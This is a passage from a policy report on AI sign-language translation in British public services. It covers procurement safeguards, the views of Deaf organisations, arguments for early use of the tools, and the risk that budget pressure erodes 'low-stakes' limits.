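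| Cabinet Office and Crown Commercial Service | Issue guidance on legal duties and Deaf involvement |
| Central government and the health service | Fund a national network of Deaf experts to advise buyers |
| Government digital services | Set up permanent Deaf advisory groups with decision-making power |
| Government | Create an independent oversight body with a Deaf majority |
| Every public body that uses BSL AI | Publish annual reports, in BSL, on use, accuracy and feedback |

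The impact assessment is probably the most useful proposal, because it starts with what the Deaf person needs and covers whether a human service would meet that need better. Hickman and colleagues also want buyers to put in writing who has the final say and how they will respond if Deaf experts recommend against AI. This would make it harder for buyers to consult Deaf people only after making the important decisions and then ignore them.

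Hickman and colleagues distinguish live interpreting from translation, which can be corrected before release. A buyer could reasonably require a Deaf translator to approve every page of a website while refusing to buy live interpreting software at all. A general rule for "BSL AI" would treat translation and live interpreting alike.

Hickman and colleagues say public bodies can implement their proposals within existing budgets, yet they also call for new core funding for the expert network, professional fees for Deaf advisers and an independent regulator. They do not estimate the total cost. For a council with one small contract, the assessment could cost more than the software. A shared national network would reduce this problem, since one assessment could serve many buyers.

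Buyers need advice on choosing AI translation tools. At the parliamentary hearing, Samantha Niblett, an MP with a background in technology, said she would be very nervous about relying on AI translation because she does not know BSL, and she asked the witnesses to recommend tools. Most purchasing managers do not know BSL either, and some may be less aware of the risk this creates.

### What Deaf organisations have asked for

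In 2018 the World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters issued a joint statement on signing avatars. They saw a use for avatars in giving fixed, pre-recorded information in places such as hotels and railway stations, but opposed using them for live or complex information or to replace human interpreters. This position is still sensible. It resembles the distinction Hickman and colleagues draw between translation and interpreting, and most viewers in Liu and colleagues' study would accept generated signing in similar places.

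By 2025 the emphasis had moved from where institutions may use the technology to who controls it. Joseph Murray, the federation's president, wrote the foreword to *BSL Is Not for Sale* with Robert Adam, chair of the BDA. They object to token consultation, want Deaf people to lead from the beginning, and cite the UN disability convention, which obliges governments to consult disabled people closely through their own organisations. A foreword to a report on Britain is weaker evidence of the federation's policy than a formal statement, but it does not suggest the federation has abandoned its earlier caution.

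The European Union of the Deaf also published an ethical framework by Filipe Venade in 2025. Hickman and colleagues cite it on two concerns beyond translation accuracy: preserving Deaf culture when using AI, and how deaf people's disadvantages can combine with discrimination over gender, ethnicity and age.

The three Deaf witnesses at the parliamentary hearing were open to AI on certain conditions. Atkinson saw "huge potential benefits" and wanted progress as quickly as possible, with Deaf people involved and free to refuse the technology. She said government should not introduce it simply to cut costs, and that avatars were not yet good enough to use. Mansell said companies had approached the BDA with products, including gloves, developed by people who could not sign and knew nothing about Deaf culture.

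These sources overlap. Two people from the BDA reviewed *BSL Is Not for Sale*, the BDA's chair co-wrote the foreword, and Mansell recommended the report to the committee six days after its launch. Their agreement is good evidence of what leading British Deaf organisations want, but it adds less to the evidence that the predicted harms will occur. The sources also all predate Google's release of SL2T in August 2026, so the judgement that live translation was not yet reliable needs checking against the newer system.

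### The case for using the tools now

A Deaf person who needs an interpreter often can't get one. Mansell told the committee that she waits two weeks for an interpreter even when she needs an urgent medical appointment. Britain originally had only eight registered interpreters for deafblind people, and some patients waited months for one. Atkinson described a deafblind patient whose doctor said earlier treatment could have helped, but it was now too late. The case shows how much harm a wait can do, although a phone app would probably not have helped this patient, who needed hands-on signing.

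Many everyday conversations never have an interpreter. Atkinson said that she has no right to one at a funeral or when talking to her neighbours, and that Deaf people cannot phone the gas, water or electricity company, the council or a hospital. An app that helped someone report a gas leak would not put an interpreter out of work. Requiring the app to match a professional interpreter would not protect signers if it left them unable to report the leak.

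The argument is even stronger outside rich countries. The World Federation of the Deaf estimates that more than 80% of deaf people live in developing countries, where trained interpreters are often scarce or absent. Training enough interpreters would take many years, even with generous funding. Software costs little to copy, and a phone that conveyed most of a message could be much better than relying on a relative who knows a few signs. Critics with access to interpreters should be careful about asking people without that access to wait for something better.

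Delay also slows the technology's improvement, because developers learn about errors from people who use a product in everyday life. Some of the faults in SL2T would be hard to find in a studio. Deaf adults can judge many risks for themselves, as hearing people do when they use machine translation abroad, so preventing them from using a flawed tool could be as patronising as forcing it on them.

This is a good reason to let people use the tools, but a weaker reason to let institutions count them as access, because an institution may have other options. Scotland's publicly funded video relay service, Contact Scotland BSL, connects signers to human interpreters day and night. England and Wales had a similar service for health appointments during the pandemic but lost it afterwards. Britain also has an emergency number with BSL interpreters, though Mansell said that the interpreting stops when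 the ambulance arrives. For a hospital in England, the fair comparison is between an app and a remote interpreter. When the only alternative to an app is nothing, that is often the result of a funding decision.

Hickman and colleagues also question how far a lack of interpreters explains the shortage of interpreting. They accept that rural areas and specialist fields have too few interpreters, but report that some interpreters are short of work while poor booking systems leave patients waiting. Their sources are a 2018 document from the interpreters' union, which has an interest in the matter, and a 2019 review of interpreting in Scotland. If this is still true, better booking could help patients sooner than new software would.

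The countries with the greatest need are the least likely to have a usable tool. Most African, South Asian and village sign languages have hardly any data, and Google's SL2T translates only ASL, so buying it would not solve a shortage of interpreters in these countries. Their governments could instead pay Deaf people to record and describe the national sign language, which would help to train interpreters and teachers as well as software.

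### Whether "low-stakes" limits can hold

Google restricts SL2T to low-stakes communication, and the 2018 statement would limit avatars to simple information. These restrictions depend on people agreeing about what is low-stakes. Hickman and colleagues point out that ordering food in a café can be life-threatening for someone with a severe allergy, and a simple question at a pharmacy can have serious consequences. The stakes can also rise mid-conversation. A patient using an app to change an appointment may mention new chest pain, and the receptionist is unlikely to stop and look for an interpreter.

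Budget pressure makes this worse because the saving is immediate and the harm is hard to see. A clinic that pays for an interpreter at every appointment with a signing patient might start using an app for reception, then for short follow-up visits, then whenever an interpreter cancels. Each step looks reasonable compared with turning the patient away. After a year, the clinic may have stopped booking interpreters for routine appointments without deciding to. Its records would still show that every patient had "communication support".

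No study has yet followed an institution through these steps, so this is a prediction. But the briefing cases suggest that high stakes alone do not ensure that institutions keep interpreters. The British government left interpreters out of two briefings during a pandemic. The White House withdrew them from briefings that covered military strikes and healthcare without arguing that they cost too much, and a hospital with a deficit would have a stronger motive to drop them because it needs to save money.

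The law offers some protection, but mostly after something has gone wrong and mostly to people who can sue. A health authority could act earlier by using its contracts to forbid using an app for consent to treatment, diagnosis and instructions about medicines, and to require staff to offer a remote interpreter first at any medical appointment. The patient could still choose the app. Staff would record what support the patient asked for, what they received and how long they waited.

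The annual reports that Hickman and colleagues propose could then show whether the app was being kept to low-stakes uses. If its use rose in medical appointments while interpreter bookings fell and patients' requests for interpreters stayed the same, the limit would be failing. The authority could also keep the interpreting budget separate, so that managers who used the app more would not gain money to spend elsewhere. Otherwise, the people responsible for enforcing the limit would save money by exceeding it.
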